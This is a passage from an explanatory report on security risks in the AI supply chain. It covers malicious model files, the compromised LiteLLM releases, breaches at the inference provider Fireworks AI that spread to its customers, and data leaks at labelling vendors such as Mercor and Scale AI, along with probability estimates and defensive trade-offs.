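This protection has limits. A bug in the loading program could still let a deliberately malformed file take control of the program. PyTorch has a restricted mode that is supposed to refuse dangerous instructions in pickle files, but in 2025 its maintainers had to fix a flaw that let a malicious file run code anyway. Some models also come with separate Python programs that the user has to run, and a safe weights file does not make those programs safe. The format also does not show whether the weights make the model misbehave.

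Malicious model files turn up on public sites. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had scanned about 4.5 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged around 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A flagged file contains something potentially dangerous, but whoever made it may not have meant harm, so the number of real attacks is much lower.

Scanners also miss some malicious models. In February 2025 another firm, ReversingLabs, described two models on Hugging Face that connected the user's computer to a machine chosen by the uploader. The site's scanner hadn't flagged them. Whoever made them had compressed the files in an unusual way and put the malicious command at the start of a broken pickle file. Python reads pickle instructions in order, so it ran the command before it reached the error. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a test of the technique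 than a working attack.

### The odds of meeting a bad release

Even 40 minutes is long enough to matter. Suppose the software firm that built the bank's assistant rebuilds it once a day, at a random time, and always fetches the newest LiteLLM. The March versions were available for about 40 of the day's 1,440 minutes, so the chance that that day's build fetched one of them is about 40 ÷ 1,440, or 2.8%.

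If 100 firms do this at unrelated times, each has a 97.2% chance of missing the window, and the chance that all of them miss it is 0.972^100, or about 6%. The chance that at least one firm installs the malware is therefore about 94%, and on average about three do. For the 104-minute window in October, each firm's chance of installing malware is 7.2%, and at least one of the 100 is almost certain to do so.

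| | One daily build | At least one of 100 independent builds | Average number hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 minutes (March) | 2.8% | 94% | 2.8 |
| 104 minutes (October) | 7.2% | Over 99.9% | 7.2 |

A firm may reasonably accept a 2.8% risk on one day, but the attacker doesn't care which firm is hit and can expect some victims every time.

The result depends on the builds being independent. If one company owned all 100 pipelines and started them at the same time, either all of them would download the bad version or none would. Many companies rebuild at midnight, and those that did so at midnight UTC would have missed both attacks. A team that rebuilt every half hour would certainly have downloaded a bad version in each attack.

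### Pinning, waiting and narrower credentials

If the software firm had pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 in March, its risk would have been zero, because its pipeline would never have downloaded the newer versions. Pinning 1.106.2 would have done the same in October. But the firm has to pin every package, including those it didn't choose. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the bad releases. A programmer who installed one of those could have got the malware without asking for LiteLLM.

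A pipeline that ignores any version less than a day old would also have skipped the malicious releases, because PyPI blocked them all within two hours. After March, Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar waiting period for the packages that LiteLLM itself uses.

Waiting works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. In October, a security researcher found it in under half an hour. In March, a bug in the attackers' code crashed people's computers, which did a lot to reveal the malware. Malware that did nothing noticeable might have stayed undetected through a delay of a day, or even a week.

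Narrow credentials would have reduced what the malware could steal, though they wouldn't have kept it out of the firm's pipeline. If the build machine had held a single key that could download the firm's own code and expired after an hour, that key would have been useless by the time the October attacker was testing Amazon credentials. If the machine had also held permanent passwords for the customer database and the company's cloud account, the malware would have stolen those too. The benefit shrinks if the malware stays on the machine, because it can steal each new key as it arrives.

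Tighter limits on suppliers' credentials would have helped everyone. If LiteLLM's scanner, Trivy, had been unable to read the publishing tokens in March, attackers could not have used it to steal them. If the agents' token had only let them propose changes, the October attacker would have needed another way to take over the release pipeline. Customers can't set these limits themselves, but they can ask suppliers about them.

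### The cost of waiting

Staying on an old version to avoid malware can leave a firm exposed to other flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it could confirm a later one as safe. Some weeks later, it announced that every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a serious flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the part of the gateway that checks users' keys. An attacker could send text that the database would treat as a command. Version 1.82.6 is in that range, so a firm that had pinned it and not updated since was open to this attack.

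Penligent, a security company, reports that according to another firm, Sysdig, attempts to exploit the flaw began about 36 hours after a public database listed it. The attempts targeted the tables where LiteLLM stores its keys for model providers. LiteLLM had released the fix before it published its warning, which gave users who update promptly a head start. If the fix had come out at the same time as the listing, a firm that waits one day to install updates would have had it about twelve hours before the first attempts, while a firm that waits seven days would have been exposed to them for about five and a half days.

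A sensible compromise is to delay ordinary updates but let a person approve security fixes immediately. That person should confirm the fix through a separate channel, such as the project's published advisory, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. This takes staff time, and a small team may not have anyone to do it.

Even updating promptly may not be fast enough, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. LiteLLM, in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (2026), argues that AI agents can now turn a fix into an attack before users have time to upgrade. The company therefore sends fixes for the most severe flaws to a private registry first and makes them public later. This gives organisations with access to the registry time to test and install each fix. Everyone else unknowingly runs the vulnerable version a little longer, and could be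 attacked if someone finds the flaw independently or obtains the private fix.

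## What is exposed when an outside company runs the model?

An inference provider can read every question its customers send to a model and every answer the model returns. It may also store their files, training examples, customised models and keys to other systems. In October 2026, thieves broke into one large provider, Fireworks AI, twice in three weeks. They took stored data and keys, but Fireworks has found no evidence that they read live questions or answers.

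### What the provider needs

A model can't process an encrypted prompt (the text a customer sends it), so the provider has to decrypt it before running the model. A prompt usually contains more than what the user typed. When someone asks the bank's assistant why her card didn't work, the software firm may send the whole conversation, several passages from the help pages and a list of her recent payments.

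| What the provider may receive | Does it need this? |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts and answers | Yes, but often only for the seconds it takes to answer |
| Uploaded files | Only the parts that the task requires |
| Fine-tuning data | Only if the provider does the training, and only until it finishes |
| Custom weights, which the customer has paid to adapt | Yes, for as long as the provider runs that model |
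| Keys to the customer's other systems | Seldom, since the customer can usually fetch the data and send it |
| Records of who used the model and how | Enough to calculate the bill, which rarely requires the text itself |

Some providers delete prompts and answers as soon as they have finished processing them, a policy called zero data retention. Fireworks applies it by default to its main service for running models, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). An intruder then can't read conversations that have already been deleted. But the policy doesn't cover files that a customer has stored with the provider for another purpose, and it can't stop an intruder from reading conversations while the machines are processing them.

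Companies also share a lot of data because it is convenient. OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to study how programmers used the website where they manage their OpenAI accounts. A breach at Mixpanel exposed analytics data about some of those programmers and a limited number of ChatGPT users, but no conversations, passwords or keys. Mixpanel was a fourth party to software firms with OpenAI accounts, and OpenAI could have run its models for them without giving Mixpanel any data.

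### October 6: misuse of Fireworks' own credentials

Fireworks runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and helps them train their own versions. On 6 October it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which summarises the company's two public bulletins, the intruder had used the credentials to reach environment variables (settings that a program reads when it runs) in a limited number of customers' accounts. Those customers had stored keys and tokens there for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs.

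In its first bulletin, Fireworks wrote that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or live traffic. A month later, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. The intruder couldn't take payment card numbers because Fireworks doesn't store them. As of mid-November, the company hadn't explained how its credentials were stolen.

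### October 23 and 24: a breach at the provider's provider

Fireworks rented some of its research and development machines from an outside cloud company, which had its own security incident on 23 October. The next day, intruders used that incident to reach Fireworks' development machines and run a program there, which led to the theft of more customer data. The material they reached included invoices, payment histories and datasets, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the breach, who said it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

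This was a fourth-party failure, since only Fireworks had a contract with the cloud company. A customer could have received honest answers to a security questionnaire about Fireworks' main service and still learned nothing about the machines its engineers used for experiments. But Fireworks shares the responsibility because it decided what those machines could access. If they had held only invented data, the same intrusion would have harmed its customers much less.

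Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had a similar breach in April 2026. One of its employees used an AI tool from Context.ai, a company most Vercel customers had probably never heard of. According to Vercel (2026), attackers compromised Context.ai, took over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. They decrypted environment variables that Vercel classed as "non-sensitive".

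### What happened to Uber

Uber, Cursor and Notion all disclosed breaches in the weeks after the first Fireworks intrusion. David points out that no one has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three.

Uber is the least certain case, because it hasn't named the provider involved. TechCrunch reported that it was Fireworks, and the dates fit. Uber says a provider told it on 9 October that someone had stolen credentials and used them to enter Uber's account. Uber cut its data connections to the provider and found by 13 October that the intruder had accessed personal information, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). David dates the access to 7 October. If the provider was Fireworks, the intruder was reading Uber's data a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and began to contain it.

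The thieves accessed images of driver's licences, along with names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. Uber kept this data in cloud storage it had built for the provider's work. Delgado (2026), in *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor*, reports that Uber's cloud security team oversaw the storage but received no alert "because the unauthorized third party used valid credentials". Delgado recommends alerts based on behaviour instead. For example, if a provider normally opens a few hundred images a day, opening 100,000 in one night should trigger an alert, even if the password is correct.

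The extracted text suggests that the provider's job was to read the licences. If so, Uber needed to share them, but it is unclear whether the provider needed continuing access to so many.

An early count in EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) included only 7,870 people, using figures from Rhode Island, Massachusetts and South Carolina. A Texas filing on 13 November gave the US total as 149,346, according to Lazzaroni's *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (2026), so the early count covered about 5% of the people affected. Uber had found no misuse of the data by mid-November.

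### How a read-only key led to malware at Cursor

Cursor makes a popular program for writing code with AI. In Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, the company traces an attack that began with a key it had given Fireworks:

1. The key opened a storage area with records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor shared with Fireworks. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker copied the records.
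2. A small number of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to enter some of the online tools that Cursor used internally.
3. In those tools the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
4. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put a malicious copy of Claude Code, an add-on made by Anthropic, into Cursor's extension store.

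Cursor had sensibly made the original key read-only, so the attacker couldn't use it to change anything. But the files it could read contained other keys, so a breach of confidentiality at Fireworks led to a breach of integrity at Cursor. Removing the credentials from the records before sharing them would probably have ended the attack at the first step.

The store offered the malicious add-on for about eleven hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that the malware tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in to the user's computer. Mistakes in the malware and the lack of administrator rights on most machines usually prevented this. The malware still sent the attacker details of the computer and installed programs that kept running after the user removed the add-on.

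Cursor also reported that the attacker obtained keys belonging to less than 0.01% of customers and coding sessions from fewer than 0.05% of users. The company didn't publish the totals behind these percentages, so outsiders can't calculate how many people were affected. The attacker obtained no prompts or code from users who had switched on Privacy Mode, which keeps their sessions out of training data.

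### What Notion learned, and when

Notion makes software for notes and shared documents. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product, which required sending Fireworks prompts. Fireworks also sorted conversations into categories for Insights, a Notion feature that let customers see how they were using AI. The thieves took chat transcripts that Notion had used for Insights.

| Date in November | What happened, according to Notion (2026) |
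| --- | --- |
| 2 | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be artificial test data |
| 3 | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have accessed customers' data too |
| 8 | Fireworks confirms which data they accessed |
| 9 | Notion informs the affected customers |

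Notion reacted within a day, but deleting the data on 4 November couldn't remove copies that thieves had already made. Notion also had to rely on Fireworks to find out what had been taken, and Fireworks' first answer was incomplete.

The breach affected less than 1% of Notion's workspaces (the accounts that teams share). For the vast majority of these, the transcripts had no labels showing who wrote them or where they came from. The lack of labels makes the exposure less harmful, but people mention names, clients and passwords in conversations, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted in. Notion switched off Insights, a convenience feature, during the investigation and carried on without it.

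### Why thieves want access to models

Every request to a large model costs money, so a working key to someone else's account is easy to resell. Fireworks connects its breaches to LLMjacking, the theft of access to models, which also followed the October attack on LiteLLM. According to Greig, investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day, and some victims' bills reached $1 million before they shut the thieves out.

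Criminals have long hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency, but that drains the victim's money gradually. A stolen model account that runs up $100,000 a day costs its owner more than $4,000 an hour. A company that checks its bill once a month will find out far too late, but one with a hard limit of $1,000 a day can lose only 1% of that daily amount. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and others in reselling the access.

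However, a spending limit doesn't protect data. Even if the thieves want only cheap access to models, the same credentials can open a customer's files, which the thieves can also sell.

Any vendor that stores many customers' keys to AI models is a good target, even if it doesn't run models itself. Braintrust, which helps companies monitor their AI applications, discovered in May 2026 that intruders had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts. It told customers to replace the keys they used to reach AI models (Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). In November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported three more disclosures amid a wave of token thefts.

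### Five companies, one vendor

Suppose five companies each use a different inference provider. Each provider has a 5% chance per year of a breach that exposes its customer's data, and the breaches are independent. The chance that all five companies have data exposed in the same year is 0.05^5, or about one in 3.2 million. If all five use the same provider, with the same 5% risk, and a breach there exposes every customer, that chance is 5%.

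| Companies that lose data in a year | Five separate vendors | One shared vendor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.4% | 95% |
| One | 20.4% | 0% |
| Two | 2.1% | 0% |
| Three or four | 0.1% | 0% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 5% |
| Average number | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average is the same in both cases, because each company has a 5% risk whatever the others do. A company that cares only about its own data therefore has no reason to avoid a popular vendor. But sharing a vendor makes bad years rarer and much worse, so an insurer that covers all five companies does have a reason to avoid one, as does a government that needs at least some of its hospitals to be working on any given day.

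However, spreading the same data over five providers would raise a company's yearly risk of theft from 5% to 22.6%, because a thief needs only one copy.

The example exaggerates the danger of sharing a vendor because it assumes that a breach exposes all five companies. Fireworks has over 10,000 customers, but it reported that the first intrusion affected a limited number of accounts. If a breach at the shared vendor exposed each of the five companies with an independent probability of one in five, the chance that all five lost data would fall from 5% to one in 62,500. However, separate vendors may share a supplier. Five inference providers that rent machines from the same cloud company all depend on it, as Fireworks depended on the company that hosted its development machines.

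A big vendor can afford better security, which is a good argument for using one if its security really is better. If the shared vendor's risk were 2% instead of 5%, the average number of companies losing data would fall from 0.25 to 0.10. Each of the five companies would be safer, but the chance of all five losing data together would still be thousands of times higher than with separate vendors.

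A vendor's size doesn't guarantee good security. Investors valued Fireworks at $17.5 billion in July 2026, and its customers included well-known technology companies. It had 304 employees in August, according to Bordeaux (2026), or about one for every 33 customers. A vendor can therefore have many customers and a high valuation but a fairly small staff to protect them, and its success makes it more attractive to thieves. But Fireworks is only one case. Breaches at small vendors also get less attention, so a list of famous incidents will make large vendors look worse than they are.

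Competing developers can also share a vendor. Ofonagoro (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at the three developers involved the same outside testing company. A business that bought models from two of them to avoid relying on either one could still have depended on that testing company through both.

### When the service stops

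A provider can also fail its customers by making its service unavailable, without leaking anything. Lucidworks, which sells search and AI software, had an outage in August 2026 that was caused by its own carelessness, not by an attacker. A routine cleanup program began marking connections for deletion while customers were still using them, and then cancelled their credentials. Lucidworks (2026) traces the fault to 5 August, two days before the company was alerted and switched the program off.

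Security breaches also cause outages, because shutting services down is often the safest response. Cursor took its whole extension store offline and disabled some product features for a time. According to 杨, Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some services. Cursor was able to move all its requests to other providers, but a customer that hasn't planned how to leave a vendor may have to choose between using a compromised service and having no service.

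A second provider reduces the risk of outages, but not of leaks. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If a company can switch instantly to an equally reliable provider, and the two fail independently, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. The cheapest way for the company to get this benefit without doubling the exposure of its data is to keep the second provider ready but send it no real data until the first one fails.

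### When the model changes without notice

A customer that rents a model sends its requests to a web address and names the model it wants. The provider decides what runs under that name. It might replace the model with a newer version, add hidden instructions, or store the weights with fewer digits to save money, which can change some of the answers. The bank's assistant could start giving worse mortgage advice even though nobody at the bank or the software firm had changed anything.

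Whether this counts as a failure of integrity depends partly on the contract. A provider is entitled to improve its own product, but a customer that has tested and approved one model hasn't approved its replacement. A customer can pin a version of downloaded software and check the file's hash, but has no file to check when renting a model. Some providers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, and the customer has to trust that promise.

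The software firm can still look for changes by asking the assistant the same questions every day. Suppose it normally answers 190 of 200 test questions correctly. If it gets only 180 right one day, the model or something around it has probably changed, since chance wouldn't usually produce ten extra mistakes. With 20 questions, the same percentage drop would mean two mistakes instead of one, which could easily be luck. Even the larger test would miss a change that affected only subjects the questions didn't cover.

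## What do data-labelling vendors hold, and how has it leaked?

A data-labelling vendor holds its customers' training instructions, answers from their unreleased models, and sometimes their users' private conversations or home videos. It also holds its own workers' identity documents, tax numbers and recorded job interviews. In March 2026, an intruder stole data from Mercor, one of the largest vendors. In other cases, a vendor left confidential instructions publicly accessible on the web, and workers posted private pictures online.

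### From tagging pictures to marking answers

In the 2010s, a typical labelling job was drawing boxes around cars in photographs. Almost anyone could do this work, and companies that make robots and driverless cars still pay for it. Chatbot developers now mostly want people whose knowledge of a subject goes beyond the model's. The people who grade answers for Mercor include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

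A tax lawyer, for example, might write a problem about two sisters who sell a house they inherited. She then writes a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, with points for each item, such as four for calculating the taxable gain correctly and one for mentioning the filing deadline. She uses it to mark several answers from the model. The developer can then have a program apply the same rubric to thousands more answers.

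Some vendors also sell practice environments, which imitate real software so that a model can learn by completing tasks in them. Mercor announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a company that designs these environments.

Expert labelling exposes more information than image tagging did. Someone who draws boxes around objects in a photograph needs only the photograph, but a tax lawyer who rates a model's answers has to read those answers and the developer's standards for a good one. The vendor also has to check that she is a lawyer, so it may ask for her qualifications, a recorded interview and proof of identity.

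### What each party sees

Several parties saw the task before it reached the imaginary worker who compared two answers about a burst pipe. The developer invented some of the questions and may have taken others from real users' conversations. An unreleased version of the model wrote two answers to each question, and the developer's staff wrote instructions on how to choose between them, including whether to prefer a cautious answer to a complete one.

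The labelling company tested workers, loaded the tasks onto a platform and passed some of the tasks to the subcontractor. The subcontractor assigned them to its employees, checked a sample of their work and sent the results back up the chain.

| Party | What it sees of the developer's work | What it sees about people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Everything | Users' conversations, but often little about the workers except their scores |
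| Labelling company | The instructions, the unreleased model's answers and every task in the order | Any personal details left in the tasks, plus its own workers' identity documents, bank and tax details, recorded interviews and screen recordings |
| Subcontractor | The instructions and its share of the tasks | Any personal details in those tasks, plus its own workers' records |
| Worker | The instructions and one task at a time | Any personal details in those tasks |

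Labelling companies hold different data depending on their arrangement with the developer. If the developer owns the platform, the labelling company may not store the tasks at all, which made a difference at Mercor.

### What Mercor has confirmed

Mercor recruits experts and sells their work to AI developers, which have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It used LiteLLM, the program that attackers tampered with on 24 March 2026.

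Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a 25 June letter to affected workers, dates the intruder's access to 24–30 March. Access therefore continued for about six days after PyPI removed the malicious versions of LiteLLM, probably because the stolen credentials still worked. Mercor writes that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but doesn't say when it noticed. The letter also calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", apparently confusing it with Trivy.

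The intruder downloaded data, including personal information about some workers. In a public statement on the same day, Mercor (2026) put its workforce at nearly five million experts and wrote that "only a very limited subset had sensitive information affected". It said it had found no evidence that the data had been used for fraud, and it offered the affected people two years of free credit monitoring. Mercor also said that the breach affected no employees' data and, because many customers use their own platforms, very little customer information.

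### What Lapsus$ and others have claimed

Lapsus$, a group that steals data and demands money for it, listed Mercor on its website soon after the attack. The group claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). It posted samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* (Smalley) reports that the group claimed only "hundreds of gigabytes".

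The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists what the hackers supposedly took, based on court filings and their own claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users, and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. These figures are consistent with the claimed total of about four terabytes, but they don't confirm it.

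| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of data | Some, with no figure | About four terabytes (Lapsus$) |
| People affected | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million | More than 40,000 (a lawsuit) |
| Customers' secrets | "Very limited" impact | Possibly labelling protocols and training strategies (press reports) |
| Culprit | An unnamed intruder who used the LiteLLM malware | Lapsus$, TeamPCP or both |

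Mercor's account and its accusers' conflict less than they seem to. Forty thousand people are 0.8% of five million, so a company could honestly call them a very limited subset. The claim about videos is also consistent with that description. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video, so three terabytes would hold at most 9,000 twenty-minute interviews, enough to cover about 0.2% of Mercor's experts. Mercor's statement covers only "sensitive" information, so it leaves open whether the intruder took less sensitive details, such as email addresses, from many more people.

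It is also unclear who was responsible. TeamPCP carried out the LiteLLM attack, and GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* finds that the evidence points towards that group despite the use of Lapsus$'s name. Researchers at Wiz think the two groups have been working together, which would explain how a break-in by TeamPCP led to an extortion attempt by Lapsus$.

### How customers and workers responded

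Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) cites a Wired report that the pause was indefinite. According to the same Wired report, OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data but had not stopped any projects. Bindley (2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that a Meta spokesman had confirmed the pause and that Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web reported that Google was also assessing its exposure.

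Meta later permanently stopped working with Mercor as a result of its security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which conflicts with Teiss' report unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

Losing Meta did little visible harm to Mercor's business. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from developers of foundation models, according to 茄子. In July the company was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) describes the talks as early. The other customers' loyalty is weak evidence that the breach was minor. They may have investigated and found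 that they had lost little, but they may also have stayed because they had nowhere else to find so many experts quickly.

Workers began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four class actions that month in the federal court for Northern California, accusing the company of negligence and breach of privacy, among other things. Bindley counted at least seven across all courts by 22 April. One complaint describes its class as "over 100" people, which is the minimum for many class actions in US federal courts and not an estimate of how many people were affected.

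Some of the suits also challenge practices largely unrelated to the break-in. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with customers, and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. They also allege that some of the material it used to train customers' models may have belonged to other companies. If a contractor had adapted a confidential report from her day job, for instance, her employer's data would have gone to a vendor the employer had never dealt with. Mercor "strongly" disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

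### Why anyone would steal a set of instructions

Labelling instructions reveal what a developer wants its next model to do and where the present one fails. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project pretended to be teenagers to test how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. Anyone who read the project's instructions could have learned which competitors Meta was testing and on which subjects.

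Instructions can also be worth more than the labels they produce. A rival that steals the rubrics and the rules for applying them can hire its own experts and produce as many graded answers as it can afford, whereas stealing 10,000 graded answers saves only the cost of producing those. It also skips the trial and error, such as finding out that graders reward long answers unless told not to.

This value is limited because instructions go out of date as models improve, and hundreds or thousands of workers may already have read them. Those workers sign confidentiality agreements, but they remember what they learned when they move between vendors. No public evidence has emerged that a rival has used anything stolen from Mercor.

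A vendor that serves competitors can create a conflict of interest even when nothing is stolen. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In early December 2026, the founders of two other labelling companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Its chief executive replied that those customers bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy American models (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). The critics compete with Mercor, so they have a commercial reason to raise the subject. But a customer can't easily check whether experts who learned its methods are applying them to a rival's project.

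### Scale AI's open documents

Scale AI, an older and larger vendor, exposed similar material without a break-in. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept instructions for its customers' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents, covering work for Meta, Google and xAI. Google had marked several of its instruction manuals confidential. Some described weaknesses in Bard, its chatbot at the time, and how contractors should help fix them.

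Other files held contractors' names, private email addresses and pay, and one list named workers whom Scale suspected of cheating. Strangers who found the documents could read them and edit some of them, so they could have changed the instructions that workers followed. That would have compromised the documents' integrity as well as their confidentiality.

Scale said it was investigating and had stopped its staff from sharing documents publicly. Business Insider found no sign that anyone had misused the files, but public links leave few traces, so misuse could have gone unnoticed. The links were public for convenience, because a link that works for everyone saves a manager from granting access to each of several thousand contractors who join and leave every week.

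Scale had also given its projects code names, but these offered little protection because some documents displayed the customer's logo and contractors could often guess whose chatbot they were testing.

### A competitor buys into the vendor

Meta gave Scale's customers another reason to worry that month when it paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the company and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 but now planned to leave. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, although it said it had begun to reduce that work before the deal.

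Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data, and nobody has shown that Meta saw any of it. The customers were reacting to the risk that it might. Their security reviews would have covered Scale's passwords and staff, but an acquisition can change whose interests a vendor serves without changing anything a reviewer would inspect. A customer can protect itself with a contract that lets it leave and recover its data if a competitor buys a large share of the vendor.

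### Footage from inside homes

The best-documented leak of private pictures by labellers involved images from iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners. In 2020, development versions of the robot recorded video in the homes of employees and paid volunteers. iRobot sent images to Scale AI so that workers could label furniture and other objects. Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review in December 2022 that workers in Venezuela had posted some of the images in online groups where labellers discussed their work. Guo obtained fifteen screenshots, including one of a woman sitting on a toilet and one of a child lying on a floor.

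iRobot confirmed that the images came from its robots and ended its relationship with the supplier responsible. It stressed that these were modified machines, with a sticker warning of video recording, and that the people who used them had agreed to share data. But the participants had agreed to help iRobot improve a vacuum cleaner, and several later told Guo that they hadn't expected strangers abroad to look at the pictures. iRobot said it had shared more than two million images with Scale, so the fifteen screenshots were a tiny fraction. They are also only the ones that reached a journalist.

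In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, described a similar problem with Meta's smart glasses. Workers at Sama, a labelling company in Nairobi, told them that they had seen footage of bank cards and of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Meta's terms warned that people might review what users shared with its AI, but someone filmed while walking past a friend's glasses on a bedside table has not agreed to those terms.

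The workers saw the footage because labelling it was their job, so this was not a data breach. Their accounts come from interviews, whereas Guo had the pictures themselves. But the accounts show why a customer should ask who sees its data in normal operation, as well as who might steal it.

Sama has since begun to wind down, according to a letter to its creditors cited in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). A vendor in liquidation may no longer have the staff to guard old data or prove it has deleted it, so customers should arrange for deletion at the end of each project rather than at the end of the contract.

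### Why removing names may not be enough

A video with the names removed can still contain identifying details, such as faces, voices, tattoos, family photographs on the wall or envelopes on the kitchen table. A worker in another country is unlikely to recognise anyone, but a picture that gets online can reach people who know the house.

A combination of ordinary facts in a conversation can identify someone. Suppose a chatbot user lives in a city of 500,000 people and mentions that she is a midwife, has twins and has just broken her wrist. If one resident in 1,000 is a midwife, that leaves 500 people. If one in 50 of them has twins, that leaves ten, and if one in 100 has recently broken a wrist, the expected number is 0.1. She is probably the only person in the city who fits. This assumes the three facts are independent, which is only roughly true, but a long conversation contains many more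 than three facts.

Replacing users' names with numbers doesn't always hide who they are. AOL did this in 2006 when it published about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, and New York Times reporters soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old woman in Georgia, from her searches about her town, relatives and dog. Chatbot conversations carry the same risk, and people reveal far more in them than they did in searches.

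Removing names still helps because it stops a thief from searching a stolen file for a particular person and makes bulk fraud harder. But a vendor that holds such conversations should treat them as personal data even when they contain no names.

### Safeguards and their costs

**Secure rooms.** Workers in a secure room leave their phones outside and use computers that can't copy files or reach the open internet. This would probably have prevented the Roomba leak, but not the Mercor one, because the intruder took data from the company's systems. A secure room also can't stop workers from remembering instructions, and it suits full-time staff better than experts who work only a few hours a week. If a doctor marks answers for three hours a week and travels for two, a vendor that pays for her travel time pays for five hours to get three hours of work.

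The developer can redact data before sending it out, by blurring faces and deleting names. But if one in ten of iRobot's two million images had contained a face, software that found 99% of them would still have missed 2,000. Redaction can also ruin the task. Labellers don't need to see faces in a robot vacuum's images, but a doctor can't judge a model's advice about a drug if software has deleted the patient's age and illness.

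**Splitting tasks** among workers limits what each one learns, since someone who labels one frame of a video sees less than someone who watches the whole thing. This is easy with pictures, but someone grading the twentieth answer in a conversation has to read the first nineteen. Splitting tasks also doesn't protect against a thief who breaks into the vendor, which holds all the pieces. A developer can get that protection by dividing a project among several vendors, but it then has to train and check each of them, and it becomes more likely that at least one will leak something.

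**Labelling in-house.** A developer that employs its own labellers removes the vendor and subcontractor from the chain. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, so of every $100 a customer spends, about $33 covers recruitment, checking, other costs and profit. The developer would save that $33 but would have to do the recruitment and checking itself, and its need for specialists might change quickly, for example from forty chemists in May to none in June. Labelling in-house makes most sense for tasks that contain users' data or reveal the most about a new model.

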